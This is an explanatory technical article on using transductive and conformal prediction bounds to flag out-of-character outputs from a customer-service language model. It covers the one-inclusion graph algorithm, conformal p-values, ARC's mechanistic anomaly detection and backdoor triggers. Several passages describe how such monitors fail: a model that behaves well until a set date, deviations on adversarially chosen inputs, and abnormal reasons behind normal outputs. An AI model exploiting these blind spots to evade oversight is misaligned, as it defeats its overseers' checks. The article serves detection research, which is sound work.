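# Transductive and Conformal Prediction Bounds for Flagging Out-of-Character Model Outputs

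## What it means to check one output against a model's usual behaviour

Transductive prediction predicts the label of one new case directly from a set of labelled cases, without first settling on a general rule. Conformal prediction, a close relative, ranks the new case by how odd it looks beside the old ones. Statisticians and computer scientists developed both for problems such as reading handwritten digits or diagnosing patients, and both come with proofs about how often they go wrong. The same mathematics can be used to decide whether an answer that an AI model has just given is in character, with that answer as the new case and earlier, trusted answers as the old ones.

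Suppose an online shop uses a language model as its customer-service assistant. Staff have read 199 of its past conversations and marked whether each one stayed within policy. Most of the conversations are about refunds, and the marks show that the assistant keeps to the shop's refund rules on small claims but tends to give way on large ones and pay out money the rules do not allow. In conversation 200, a customer asks for £40 back for a kettle long after the return period has ended, and the assistant agrees. A detector is any procedure that compares this new conversation with the 199 old ones and either accepts the answer or flags it. Flagging it means judging that the output does not fit the model's usual behaviour.

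The 199 marked conversations are the trusted examples. Each pairs an input (what the customer wrote) with a label (how staff marked the reply). The shop trusts them to be typical of the assistant's behaviour, whether or not it approves of the replies, so they include the large payouts. The usual behaviour, written f, is the function from inputs to labels that the shop assumes these examples follow.

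### From free text to a yes/no label

The assistant's replies are free text, but the theory works with a short list of possible answers, usually two. Each reply therefore needs a label that records whether it has a particular property. A staff member or a second model with written instructions can assign the labels, and any mistakes they make carry into every later step.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the step as reading one bit at a time from the model, perhaps leaving out bits that matter little, such as differences in phrasing. ARC does not think this restriction changes the meaning of its theoretical results, but it matters more for an actual shop. If staff mark only whether a reply followed the refund rules, a reply that correctly refuses a refund but gives out another customer's address is labelled "stayed within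 policy". The shop could add one label for privacy and another for invented facts, but staff would have to mark all 199 conversations for each new label, and each extra detector would add its own false alarms.

### Predict the label, then compare

The basic rule sets aside the new reply's label, uses the trusted examples to predict which label the usual behaviour would give to this input, and flags the reply if the actual label differs from the prediction. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) builds a detector on this comparison. In the kettle example, small claims in the trusted examples carry the label "stayed within policy", so the detector predicts that label. It flags the reply because the actual label is "did not".

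A false alarm is a flag on an ordinary output, and a miss is a deviant output that goes unflagged. With yes/no labels, both errors require a wrong prediction. An ordinary reply to input x has the label f(x), so it is flagged only if the predictor got f(x) wrong. A deviant reply has the opposite label, so it goes unflagged only if the predictor wrongly predicted that label.

The bounds on prediction error are averages over inputs that arrive in the usual way. Ordinary outputs mostly come from such inputs, so the bounds also limit false alarms. They don't limit misses in the same way, because deviant outputs may cluster on inputs where the predictor is weak, especially if somebody chooses those inputs. A guarantee against misses therefore needs a further assumption about which inputs produce deviant outputs.

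When deviations are rare, most flags will be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose the shop's detector flags one in 200 ordinary replies, and the assistant sends 10,000 replies a day, one of which is deviant. Staff will see about 50 false flags a day and at most one true one.

### What links the new case to the old ones

In *Learning by Transduction*, which first appeared in 1998, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) consider how to classify one new point, given a number of points with known classes, when only that new point matters. Induction takes an extra step, inferring a rule from the examples and then using it to make the prediction. For a single yes/no answer, the difference is smaller than it sounds. Gammerman and Vovk point out in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (2008) that a method that can label any new input defines a rule, even if nobody writes it down. Dughmi's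 tutorial on learning theory, *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025), likewise treats transduction and induction as essentially equivalent for one new input, provided that the learner may use any rule. The equivalence breaks down when there are several inputs to label at once.

Inductive and transductive methods usually carry different kinds of guarantee. An inductive guarantee normally has two numbers, an error rate for the learned rule and the probability that the training examples were so unlucky that the rule is worse than that. A transductive guarantee has one number, the probability that this prediction is wrong, averaged over the draw of the old cases and the new case together. This suits a detector that gives one verdict. However, Shafer and Vovk (2007) stress in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* that a figure such as 95% describes the procedure before the data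 are seen. Once seen, the examples and the new input may give good reason to think that this particular prediction is less reliable than average.

Dughmi presents the transductive setting as a game of fill in the blank. An adversary chooses 200 conversations with their labels, one label is hidden at random, and the learner has to guess it from the other 199. The adversary can make the conversations as difficult as the rules permit but can't choose which label is hidden.

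The shop's new conversation is the latest one, not one chosen at random. Exchangeability is the assumption that lets the shop treat it as if it had been chosen at random. Cases are exchangeable if their joint probability is the same in every order, or, in Shafer and Vovk's informal version, if all N! orderings of any N values are equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable, although they are not independent, because each card dealt changes what is left. For the shop, exchangeability means that the new conversation, like each of the other 199, has a 1 in 200 chance of containing the largest claim and the same chance of containing the strangest reply. Conformal p-values, which measure the share of all 200 cases at least as odd as the new one, rely on this assumption for their validity.

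The exchangeability assumption fails easily, for example when returns surge after Christmas or when a reviewer has picked the 199 conversations because they were short. A fraudster breaks it deliberately by wording a message to get money out of the assistant.

Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, gave a rough version of this guarantee in an interview with Daniel Filan. If a detector has a million clean samples from a fixed source and flags anything that does not occur among them, its false alarm rate should be on the order of one in a million. By the same reasoning, the shop's 199 conversations would give a rate of about one in 200. This estimate is sound for one kind of behaviour at a time. If ordinary conversations include a thousand harmless situations, each unlikely to appear among the 199, a detector that flags all of them will raise false alarms far more often than one time in 200.

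### How much freedom the usual behaviour has

Exchangeability alone does not yield a prediction. If f could be any function, then for every set of 199 labels, one function would fit them and give "stayed within policy" on the new input, and another would fit them equally well and give "did not". A prediction therefore requires ruling some functions out, typically by assuming that the usual behaviour lies in a particular set of functions, called a hypothesis class.

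Suppose that only the size of the claim in pounds matters in a conversation. A very small class then consists of thresholds, where the assistant stays within policy up to some amount t and departs from it above t. Say the largest claim marked "stayed within policy" is £70 and the smallest marked "did not" is £90. Every threshold that fits these examples lies between the two figures and gives "stayed within policy" for a £40 kettle, so the examples determine the prediction even though they do not determine t. They do not determine the prediction for an £80 claim, because some of the fitting thresholds lie below £80 and some above.

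The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, written d, measures the size of such a class by what it can fit. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a function for every possible labelling of them, and d is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds shatter any single claim, because t can lie on either side of it. With two claims, if the smaller has the label "did not", the larger must have it too. One of the four labellings is therefore impossible, so thresholds cannot shatter two claims and d = 1.

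If the assistant can instead depart from policy only within some interval of amounts, from a to b, then d = 2. Intervals shatter two claims, since an interval can cover both, either one, or neither. They cannot shatter three, because no interval covers the smallest and the largest while leaving out the middle one. This extra freedom leaves more labels undetermined. If the largest claim among the trusted examples is £300, with the label "did not", then thresholds predict "did not" for a claim of £500, but intervals allow either label because b may lie anywhere above £300. Intervals also weaken the best-known guarantee for predicting one label from n examples, an error probability of at most d/(n+1), which is 1/200 for thresholds and 2/200 for intervals.

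That guarantee applies only in the realizable setting, where some function in the class fits every trusted label exactly. If one £30 claim is labelled "did not" among dozens of small claims handled by the rules, no threshold fits every label, and the guarantee no longer holds for thresholds. A member of staff may have marked the conversation wrongly, or the assistant may have been reacting to something other than the amount. The fallback in learning theory is the agnostic setting, where, as Dughmi explains, the data may be anything and the learner is judged only on errors beyond those of the best function in the class. This guarantee is weaker for a detector than it looks, because the best function's own errors also cause false alarms.

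### Who supplies the labels, and what random outputs do to them

In the shop, people read the conversations and decide which ones to trust. This is slow, which is one reason to care about methods that work with a few hundred examples. The alternative is to use the model's past outputs unvetted and treat whatever it mostly does as its usual behaviour. Christiano and colleagues set up their problem this way. Their detector can draw unlimited labelled samples, but the labels come from the same function it is checking. Such examples are easy to collect, but a few of them may already be deviant. The deviation rate, ε, is the share of ordinary inputs on which the model departs from its usual behaviour. If ε is one in a thousand, then 199 unvetted examples contain at least one deviant label about 18% of the time. In the interview with Filan, Xu avoids this problem by assuming that the starting set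 is clean, and says openly that this is an assumption.

A further difficulty is that language models normally pick their words partly at random. The same message about the same kettle, sent ten times, might bring nine refusals and one refund, so there is no single usual answer for f(x) to represent. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem because they work with fixed functions that return 0 or 1. If a model grants the refund one time in ten, even the best possible predictor, which would always predict a refusal, would mismatch 10% of ordinary replies to that message. That is twenty times the 1/200 in the threshold example.

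The shop can deal with this in three ways, each with a drawback. It can switch the randomness off, if its customers will accept the resulting replies. It can treat the random numbers as part of the input, which makes f a function again, but probably one too irregular to belong to any small class. Or it can run each message many times and take the majority label, but then it is checking the model's tendency rather than the reply the customer received. Randomness is less of a problem for conformal methods, which need the pairs of input and label to be exchangeable but allow the label to vary for the same input. Their false-alarm guarantee still holds, but they will seldom flag a one-in-ten refund because it no longer counts as especially unusual.

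### Odd inputs, odd outputs and odd reasons

Xu illustrates ordinary anomaly detection with a factory that measures its widgets and throws out any that lie several standard deviations from the average. Applied to the assistant's incoming messages, this method picks out unusual inputs, such as a complaint in Welsh when all 199 trusted conversations were in English. The assistant may still handle that complaint perfectly well. Gammerman and Vovk describe a similar case, in which a system trained on images of digits receives an image of a letter. Their method gives every label a low score, which indicates that the input itself is strange.

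In the kettle refund, the input is an ordinary £40 claim and only the model's reply is unusual. Predict-and-compare is designed for such cases. It handles the Welsh complaint badly because the trusted examples may not support a sound prediction to compare the reply with.

An unusual internal process can also produce a usual output. Suppose the assistant refuses a late refund, as it nearly always does on small claims, but this time it refuses because something in the message suggested that the customer was an inspector. The label and the prediction are both "stayed within policy", so no method that uses only labels can distinguish this reply from an honest refusal.

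This last possibility brought the subject to the attention of people working on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. In 2022 Paul Christiano, then at ARC, described joint work with Xu in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. The post imagines a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. Usually the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there, but it might predict the same picture because a robber will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. Christiano proposes finding the normal reason for the prediction on cases known to be free of tampering, then checking whether that reason also explains each new prediction. He distinguishes this from searching for outlying inputs, because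 a model may handle an innocent input abnormally or a strange one normally.

Christiano's larger concern was a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and stops when it sees an opportunity. The obstacle, as his post acknowledges, was that nobody had an adequate definition of a "reason" or an "explanation" for what a neural network does. Researchers have since used working substitutes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), a set of trusted samples defines what is normal, and the detector must determine whether a new output arose in the same way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports detectors that separate normal from abnormal cases very well on some tasks, but none that is effective across all models and tasks.

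Christiano and colleagues prove results for a narrower case, in which someone has altered a model so that it gives a different answer on a particular input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. The change always shows in the label, which makes predict-and-compare possible. The detector also sees the suspicious input. Without an input to examine, finding out whether a model has a hidden trigger can be computationally infeasible, and ARC expected recognising a trigger when shown one to be "radically easier".

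### Out of character and harmful

An output can be odd in any of these ways without being harmful. If the law changes and the assistant rightly begins to refund faulty kettles after the return period, every such refund on a small claim is out of character, and a good detector will flag it. ARC met the same problem in its vault example. A model trained only on quiet nights may produce a clever way to stop a robber, and the detector may flag the rescue as readily as the tampering.

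The opposite error is more worrying because no flag draws attention to it. The check treats whatever the trusted examples contain as normal by definition; Xu speaks of a white list. The shop's assistant has been overpaying on large claims all along, and the 199 conversations include these overpayments. The next £300 payout will therefore match the prediction and pass, and a better predictor makes this more certain.

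Filan raised a harder case with Xu, in which an AI checks the date every morning and plans to behave well until day 50, but all the trusted examples come from the first 40 days. A detector that reads labels has nothing to flag until an output on day 50 departs from the pattern. Filan doubted that a detector of internal processes would do better, since the AI looks at the date and acts accordingly every day. Xu answered that the check had always given the same result during training, and that a detector should treat any change in such a constant as an anomaly. He granted that this policy would also flag a harmless model the first time it encountered the date 2024.

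## Predicting one label from a few examples with the one-inclusion graph

Predict-and-compare works with any predictor, but the error bound of d/(n+1) is specific to the one-inclusion graph algorithm. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced it in *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points* (1990), a technical report that became a journal article in 1994. When several functions fit the trusted examples but label the new input differently, earlier guarantees held whichever function the learner picked. The one-inclusion graph algorithm has a better way to pick, and Rubinstein, Bartlett and Rubinstein, in *Shifting* (2008), credit it with improving the best earlier bound by a factor of order log n.

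### The algorithm

The algorithm takes n trusted examples, one new input and a hypothesis class, and returns a label for the new input.

1. Put the n trusted inputs and the new input together, and set all the labels aside.
2. List every way in which functions in the class label these n+1 inputs. Each labelling is a string of n+1 zeros and ones, and functions that agree on all n+1 inputs share one entry.
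3. Join two labellings with an edge if they differ at exactly one input. The result is the one-inclusion graph.
4. Give every edge a direction, so that the largest number of edges pointing away from any one labelling is as small as possible. The number pointing away from a labelling is its out-degree.
5. Bring back the n trusted labels and find the labellings that match them. If only one matches, predict the label it gives to the new input. If two match, they differ only at the new input, so an edge joins them. Predict the label in the labelling that this edge points to.

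The algorithm does nearly all its work before it uses any labels. The directions in step 4 depend only on the set of n+1 inputs, so they would be the same if a different one of those inputs were the new one, and the proof relies on this.

### Four claims and five labellings

For thresholds on four refund claims, of £20, £50, £80 and £110, the graph is small enough to write out. The label 0 means "stayed within policy" and 1 means "did not". Of the sixteen possible strings, a threshold can produce only the five in which no 0 follows a 1: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. Each differs from the next at one claim, and all other pairs differ at two or more, so the graph is a path of five labellings and four edges. If every edge points towards the labelling with more zeros, 0000 has out-degree 0 and the other four have out-degree 1.

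Suppose the true labels are 0011 and the £80 claim is the new one. The three known labels match both 0001 and 0011. The edge between them points to 0001, so the algorithm predicts 0 and is wrong. If the £50 claim is new, the known labels match 0011 and 0111, the edge points to 0011, and the prediction is right. If the £20 claim is new, only 0011 matches, because no threshold produces 1011. The table gives the outcome for every true labelling and every choice of new claim, with "tie" where two labellings match.

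| True labels | £20 is new | £50 is new | £80 is new | £110 is new | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | right | right | right | right (tie) | 0 |
| 0001 | right | right | right (tie) | wrong (tie) | 1 |
| 0011 | right | right (tie) | wrong (tie) | right | 1 |
| 0111 | right (tie) | wrong (tie) | right | right | 1 |
| 1111 | wrong (tie) | right | right | right | 1 |

No row has more than one error. If the new claim is equally likely to be any of the four, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most 1/4, whatever the true threshold. Directing the edges differently cannot lower this worst-case probability, because each edge has to point away from some labelling.

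For thresholds, following these directions means predicting "did not" only for claims at least as large as the smallest one already marked "did not". Staff could apply this rule by hand. It fails only when the new claim is the smallest of all the claims with that label, which has at most a 1 in 200 chance of happening among 200 exchangeable claims.

### Why the error is at most d/(n+1)

The first of the general proof's three steps matches errors to edges. For n+1 fixed inputs, let v be the labelling that the usual behaviour gives them. When one label is hidden, v always matches the remaining labels, because the class contains the usual behaviour. If no other labelling in the class matches, the prediction is right. If a second labelling matches, the prediction is right when the edge between the two points to v and wrong when it points away. The number of errors over all n+1 choices of hidden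 label therefore equals the out-degree of v. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning by Transductive Local Complexity* (2023) states this identity for any number of labels.

The second step shows that some choice of directions keeps every out-degree at or below d. Every edge points away from one of its ends, so this is possible only if the graph has at most d times as many edges as labellings. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches a proof of this bound using a technique called shifting. Shifting takes one input and changes its label from 1 to 0 in every labelling, unless the changed labelling is already on the list. It repeats this for all the inputs until nothing changes. Each step keeps the list the same length, does not reduce the number of edges, and does not raise the VC dimension.

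In the final list, changing any 1 to a 0 always gives another labelling on the list. So if a labelling has k ones, the list contains all 2^k ways of labelling those k inputs. The list therefore shatters those inputs, so k is at most d. Each edge joins a labelling to one with exactly one fewer 1. If we assign each edge to the labelling with more ones, no labelling is assigned more than d edges. The original graph had no more edges than this one, so it also had at most d edges per labelling on average.

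The same limit holds for every part of the graph, since removing labellings from the list cannot raise its VC dimension. Suppose each labelling has d tokens, and each edge must be matched with a token from one of its two ends. Any group of edges that touches w labellings has at most dw edges, and those labellings have dw tokens between them. By Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result on matchings, every edge can therefore have its own token. If each edge points away from the labelling that supplied its token, no out-degree exceeds d. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found the directions by an equivalent network-flow calculation.

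A quicker method, which *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014) uses in a proof, is to remove a labelling that has few edges, point those edges away from it, and repeat. The graph has at most d times as many edges as labellings, and each edge joins two labellings, so the average labelling has at most 2d edges. The method therefore guarantees an out-degree of at most 2d. It would guarantee at most d if every such graph had a labelling with at most d edges. Dima Kuzmin and Warmuth had conjectured this, but Rubinstein and colleagues found counterexamples.

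The last step uses exchangeability. Given the set of n+1 cases, the new case is equally likely to be any of them. The probability of a wrong prediction is therefore the out-degree of v divided by n+1, which is at most d/(n+1). This bound holds for every set, so it also holds on average, with no other assumption about where the inputs come from.

The bound can be improved only slightly. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) shows that it is optimal to within a factor that approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. Choosing edge directions at random, with suitable probabilities, can give some improvement. On the path of five labellings, this can spread the four edges evenly, so that each labelling gets 4/5 of an edge, which cuts the worst-case error from 1/4 to 1/5. Rubinstein and colleagues derived a general formula for the gain,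 which shrinks quickly. With 200 cases, the bound falls from 1/200 to 1/201 for d = 1, and from 10% to about 9.9% for d = 20.

The gain over the older guarantees is much larger. Rubinstein and colleagues state a bound for learners that output any function in the class that fits the examples. With 200 cases, this bound is about 22% for d = 1 and exceeds 100% for d = 20. Part of this gap arises because the older proof is loose. For thresholds, the graph is a path, so each labelling has at most two edges, and even a learner that breaks ties carelessly errs on at most two of the 200 cases.

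### From a prediction to a flag

With the shop's 199 trusted conversations, the bound for thresholds is 1/200, or 0.5%, but thresholds are a very simple class. Suppose instead that the assistant weighs 19 features of a conversation, such as the size of the claim, the age of the purchase and the number of angry messages, and departs from policy when the weighted total passes some cut-off. These functions are called half-spaces, and with 19 features their VC dimension is 20. The bound is then 20/200, or 10%, and the shop would need 3,999 trusted conversations to bring it back to 0.5%. The list in step 2 could also grow to as many as about 1.8 × 10^27 labellings for 200 inputs and d = 20, so the algorithm can be impractical to run even when its error bound is good.

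A false alarm requires a wrong prediction, so the false-alarm rate is at most d/(n+1). For 10,000 replies a day, this means up to 50 false flags a day for thresholds and 1,000 for the weighted rule.

The bound also applies to missed deviations when the new input comes from the same source as the others and the assistant gives the opposite of its usual label for a reason unrelated to the input. The algorithm does not use the new label, so its prediction is as reliable as before. It misses the deviation with probability at most d/(n+1), so it catches at least 99.5% of such deviations for thresholds and at least 90% for the weighted rule.

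If deviations occur only on a share p of inputs, all the predictor's errors may fall on those inputs, so the error bound limits the miss rate there to d/((n+1)p). For thresholds and a share of one in a thousand, this limit is 5, which is uninformative because a miss rate cannot exceed 1.

Both rates also depend on clean trusted labels and on a class that contains the usual behaviour. When either condition fails, step 5 may find no matching labelling, and the algorithm then makes no prediction. The shop would notice a missing prediction, so a wrong label that still fits some threshold does more harm. In the earlier example, where the threshold lay between £70 and £90, suppose a reviewer marks the £70 conversation "did not" by mistake. A threshold just below £70 fits the examples, and the algorithm now predicts "did not" for a £75 claim. The shop would then flag a correct refusal of that claim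 and let a wrong payment through.

### One unlucky set of examples

The bound of d/(n+1) is an average over the choice of trusted examples, but a shop that marks 199 conversations once and uses them for a year has only one set, and its error rate depends on that set. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, gives a weak guarantee for a single set. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, the error rate is at most d/((n+1)δ). For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so the limit is 10% for thresholds, where d = 1. For d = 20 the limit is 200%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

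The best possible guarantee is much stronger, of order d/n + (1/n)·log(1/δ), so requiring more confidence (a smaller δ) loosens the bound only slightly. In 2004 Warmuth posed the open problem of whether the one-inclusion graph algorithm always achieves this guarantee. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) proved in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* that it does not. Their proof uses the freedom left in step 4, where many choices of direction may keep the out-degrees low.

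The main illustration is the class of functions that give the label 1 to at most one input, which would suit an assistant that follows policy on every message with at most one exception. This class has VC dimension 1. Its graph is a star, with the all-zero labelling in the centre and an edge to each labelling that has a single 1. If the assistant always follows policy, the centre is the true labelling, and the algorithm makes no errors when every edge points to it. But an out-degree of 1 is within the limit, so one edge may point outwards, and the algorithm will then wrongly predict an exception at one of the n+1 inputs.

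Errors can be concentrated on certain training examples, depending on which input gets the wrong prediction in each possible set of n+1. For example, with n = 2 and four equally likely inputs, numbered 1 to 4, we can choose the outward edges so that the wrong prediction falls on input 2 in the set {1, 2, 4}, on 3 in {1, 3, 4}, on 1 in {1, 2, 3} and on 4 in {2, 3, 4}. Each set has one error, as the rules allow. But a learner whose two examples are 1 and 4, or 2 and 3, gets both remaining inputs wrong, while a learner with any other pair gets both right.

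The same construction works for any n. Number 2n inputs from 1 to 2n, and call a sample of n distinct inputs bad if its sum leaves a chosen remainder on division by 2n+1. In the small case, {1, 4} and {2, 3} both sum to 5, which leaves remainder 0. Adding one input to each of two different bad samples never produces the same set of n+1 inputs, because the added inputs would have to be equal, and then the samples would be too. The predictor can therefore be wrong on every unseen input after a bad sample and still make at most one error in each set of n+1. At least one of the 2n+1 remainders is shared by at least 1/(2n+1) of all samples. If that remainder is chosen, each of those samples leads to errors on all the unseen inputs, which are half of the total. With n = 199, at least one sample in 399 gives a detector that is wrong half the time, although the average error is within the bound of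 1/200.

Aden-Ali and colleagues extended the construction to every class that contains stars of unlimited size. For any such class and any δ between order d/n and a constant, they found directions with out-degrees of order d whose error rate is of order d/(nδ) with probability at least δ. Markov's inequality therefore gives about the best guarantee available. The result applies to intervals and to half-spaces with two or more features, including the weighted rule with 19 features.

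For some classes, at least one way of directing the edges still achieves the optimal guarantee. This holds when the intersection of any two functions in the class, meaning the function that gives 1 only where both do, is also in the class. The edges can then be directed to produce a cautious rule that predicts 1 only when all the functions that fit the examples agree on 1. The shop's hand rule for thresholds is an example. The same class may have both good and bad directions, and a low out-degree is not enough to identify a good one.

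There are also general repairs. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth ran the algorithm on separate parts of the examples and selected among the results, which gives an error rate of order (d/n)·log(1/δ). *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023), a later paper from the four researchers who disproved Warmuth's conjecture, reaches the optimal guarantee by combining predictors trained on longer and longer initial portions of the examples. Another repair is to vote over repeated predictions, as in the backdoor detection game.

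### More than two labels

If staff mark each reply as a refusal, a partial refund or a full refund, up to three labellings can match the trusted labels in step 5, differing only at the new input. Each edge then becomes a hyperedge, a set that may contain more than two labellings, and directing it means choosing one member as the prediction. The out-degree of a labelling is the number of hyperedges that contain it but are directed to another member, and it still equals the number of errors.

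With more than two labels, any wrong prediction causes a false alarm on an ordinary reply, but the detector misses a deviant reply only if the wrong prediction matches that reply's label. For example, if the assistant usually refuses refunds but this time gives a full one, a detector that wrongly predicts a partial refund still flags the reply, because the prediction and the reply differ.

With more than two labels, the Natarajan dimension can replace the VC dimension as the measure of capacity. It is the largest number of inputs that can each be given two different labels so that the class contains every combination of those choices. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (Kalavasis, Velegkas and Karbasi, 2022) gives the rates for a fixed number of labels k. The hypergraph version of the algorithm has an expected error of at most the order of the Natarajan dimension times log(k)/n,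 and no method can guarantee an error below the order of the Natarajan dimension divided by n. Using three labels instead of two therefore adds little to the shop's error bound.

If the label were the full text of the reply, the number of labels would have no useful limit. Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* that the Natarajan dimension then doesn't determine whether a class can be learned. They constructed a class that has Natarajan dimension 1 but that no algorithm can learn. The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension does determine learnability. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a finite collection of labellings with the following property: for every labelling and every input, some other labelling in the collection differs at that input and nowhere else. With two labels, only the complete set of labellings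 has this property, but with more labels, much sparser collections can have it. Brukhim and colleagues give an example with 54 labellings of three inputs, drawn from 27 labels, whose Natarajan dimension is 1.

In such a collection on m inputs, each labelling belongs to m hyperedges with at least two members. However the hyperedges are directed, each points away from all but one of its members, so the average out-degree is at least m/2. For some true labelling, the algorithm therefore gets at least half of the hidden labels wrong. Learning is possible when the DS dimension is finite, but the error bound that Brukhim and colleagues prove grows as the dimension to the power 3/2, with additional logarithmic factors, and is weaker than d/(n+1).

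### Guarantees for several groups at once

Even if the overall error rate is 0.5%, the rate may be much higher among, say, conversations about faulty goods. The shop may want the error rate in each of several groups of conversations to be as low as a predictor built for that group alone could achieve. If the groups do not overlap, a single predictor can achieve this for all of them. Every edge concerns one input, and that input belongs to at most one group, so the shop can choose the edge directions for each group separately.

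When groups overlap, an edge may need to point one way for one group and the opposite way for another. In *The price of multi-group transductive learning*, Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026) construct a class and k overlapping groups such that, for any one group, some choice of directions makes at most one error. Yet any single choice for all the groups, even a random one, makes at least (k−1)/2 errors on average in some group, for some true labelling. The construction needs k(k−1)/2 conversations, so 200 are enough for 20 groups. Each group then has 19 conversations, and each conversation used belongs to exactly two groups. A predictor built for one group errs on at most one of its 19 conversations, but a predictor that serves all 20 groups errs, for some true labelling, on an average of at least half the conversations in some group.

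Bergam and colleagues also proved that the errors need not be much worse than this. Some choice of directions keeps the errors in every group within a factor of k of the best possible for that group alone, and another method keeps them within a factor on the order of the square root of the number of cases.

The loss is much smaller if the conversations are independent draws from one distribution. For a group chosen without reference to the sample, it is then at most a factor of order log n. Bergam and colleagues attribute this result to *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which also shows that its method is computationally intractable. If a critic sees the sample before picking the group with the worst errors, the factor is between log n and (log n)², up to constants. Exchangeability alone does not guarantee these smaller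 losses, because a fixed, difficult set of conversations in random order is also exchangeable.

*A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, March 2026), which is still in circulation, makes a stronger claim. It presents an algorithm with an error of at most d/(n+1) in every group, where d is the VC dimension of the class within that group. The proof relies on a lemma that one set of edge directions can suit all groups, which a construction in their later paper contradicts. The later paper's acknowledgements thank a reviewer for finding a critical error in a submission. The per-group bound of d/(n+1) therefore has no valid proof for overlapping groups, and anyone who wants a bound for each group can either keep the groups separate or accept the larger factors.

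## Ranking one output among trusted ones with conformal p-values

The one-inclusion graph gives the shop an error bound only if someone first specifies a hypothesis class that contains the assistant's usual behaviour, and the bound grows with the capacity of that class. Conformal p-values don't require a hypothesis class. The shop chooses a rule that scores how unusual each conversation is compared with the others, ranks the new conversation among the trusted ones by that score, and flags it if its score is near the highest.

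### From a score to a p-value

The rule, called a nonconformity score, takes a case (an input together with its label) and returns a number that is higher for odder cases. For example, the shop could have a second model estimate the probability of each label from the customer's message, without the reply. The score would then be 1 minus the estimated probability of the actual label. A payout against the rules would get a higher score when the second model had given a breach a lower probability.

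With n trusted cases, the conformal p-value of the new case is

p = (1 + number of trusted cases that score at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

The 1 in the numerator counts the new case itself. The shop chooses a level α, the false-alarm rate it will tolerate, and flags the output when p is at most α.

Suppose the shop has 19 trusted conversations, with these scores in ascending order: 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.35, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.83. For the kettle, the second model gave "stayed within policy" a probability of 94%, but the assistant paid, so the score is 0.94. No trusted conversation scores as high, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. If the second model had given a probability of 70%, the score would be 0.70, one trusted conversation would score higher, and p would be 2/20 = 0.10. For a reply that scores 0.10, ten trusted conversations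 score at least as high, so p = 11/20 = 0.55. At α = 0.05, the shop flags only the reply that scored 0.94.

Standard conformal prediction runs this calculation for every possible label and returns the set of labels whose p-values exceed α. A detector needs to run it only for the label that occurred, and it flags the output exactly when that label would fall outside the set.

### Why false alarms stay at or below α

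If we compute a p-value for each of the 20 conversations by ranking it against the other 19, and no two scores are equal, the p-values are 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to 20/20, each occurring once. At α = 0.10, exactly two conversations qualify for a flag. If the new conversation is ordinary and exchangeable with the rest, it is equally likely to have any of the 20 p-values, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/20.

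The general proof also covers ties. Let k be the number of the n+1 cases whose p-values are at most α, and consider the lowest-scoring of these k. All k cases score at least as high as it does, so its p-value is at least k/(n+1). That p-value is also at most α, so k is at most α(n+1). The new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so the probability that it is one of these k is at most α.

Ties can only make the procedure more cautious. Without them, the false-alarm rate falls short of α by less than 1/(n+1).

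This exchangeability step also ended the proof of d/(n+1), but here the counting before it needs no graph or hypothesis class. The proof works for any score, good or bad, whether it comes from a simple distance or a neural network with a trillion parameters, as long as the scores are exchangeable. The shop must therefore compute the new case's score in the same way as the others.

### Recomputing the score or fixing it in advance

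That requirement is easy to break by accident. Suppose the score is the distance from a conversation to the nearest one on the trusted list. Each trusted conversation scores zero because its nearest match is itself, while nearly every new conversation has a positive score. Those new conversations then score higher than all 199 trusted ones, so each gets p = 1/200 and is flagged at α = 0.005.

Full conformal prediction avoids this by treating the new case as one of the group:

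1. Add the new case to the n trusted ones.
2. Score each of the n+1 cases against the other n.
3. Compute the share of cases that score at least as high as the new one.
4. Flag the new case if this share is at most α.

Every trusted case is now compared with a set that includes the new case and leaves out the trusted case itself, so all the cases are treated the same way. However, step 2 must be repeated for each new output. If scoring a case means training a model on the others, the shop needs 200 training runs per reply, or two million a day for 10,000 replies. Training one model on all 200 cases and scoring each case by how badly the model fits it would take only one run per reply. But a model flexible enough to fit every case perfectly would give them all the same score, so the detector would never flag anything.

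Split conformal prediction learns the score from one set of cases, fixes it, and then applies it to a separate calibration set and to the new output. The calibration scores are computed only once, so each new output only has to be scored once and compared with the stored list. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, describe both versions and use the split one to label the steps of language-model agents as successes or failures.

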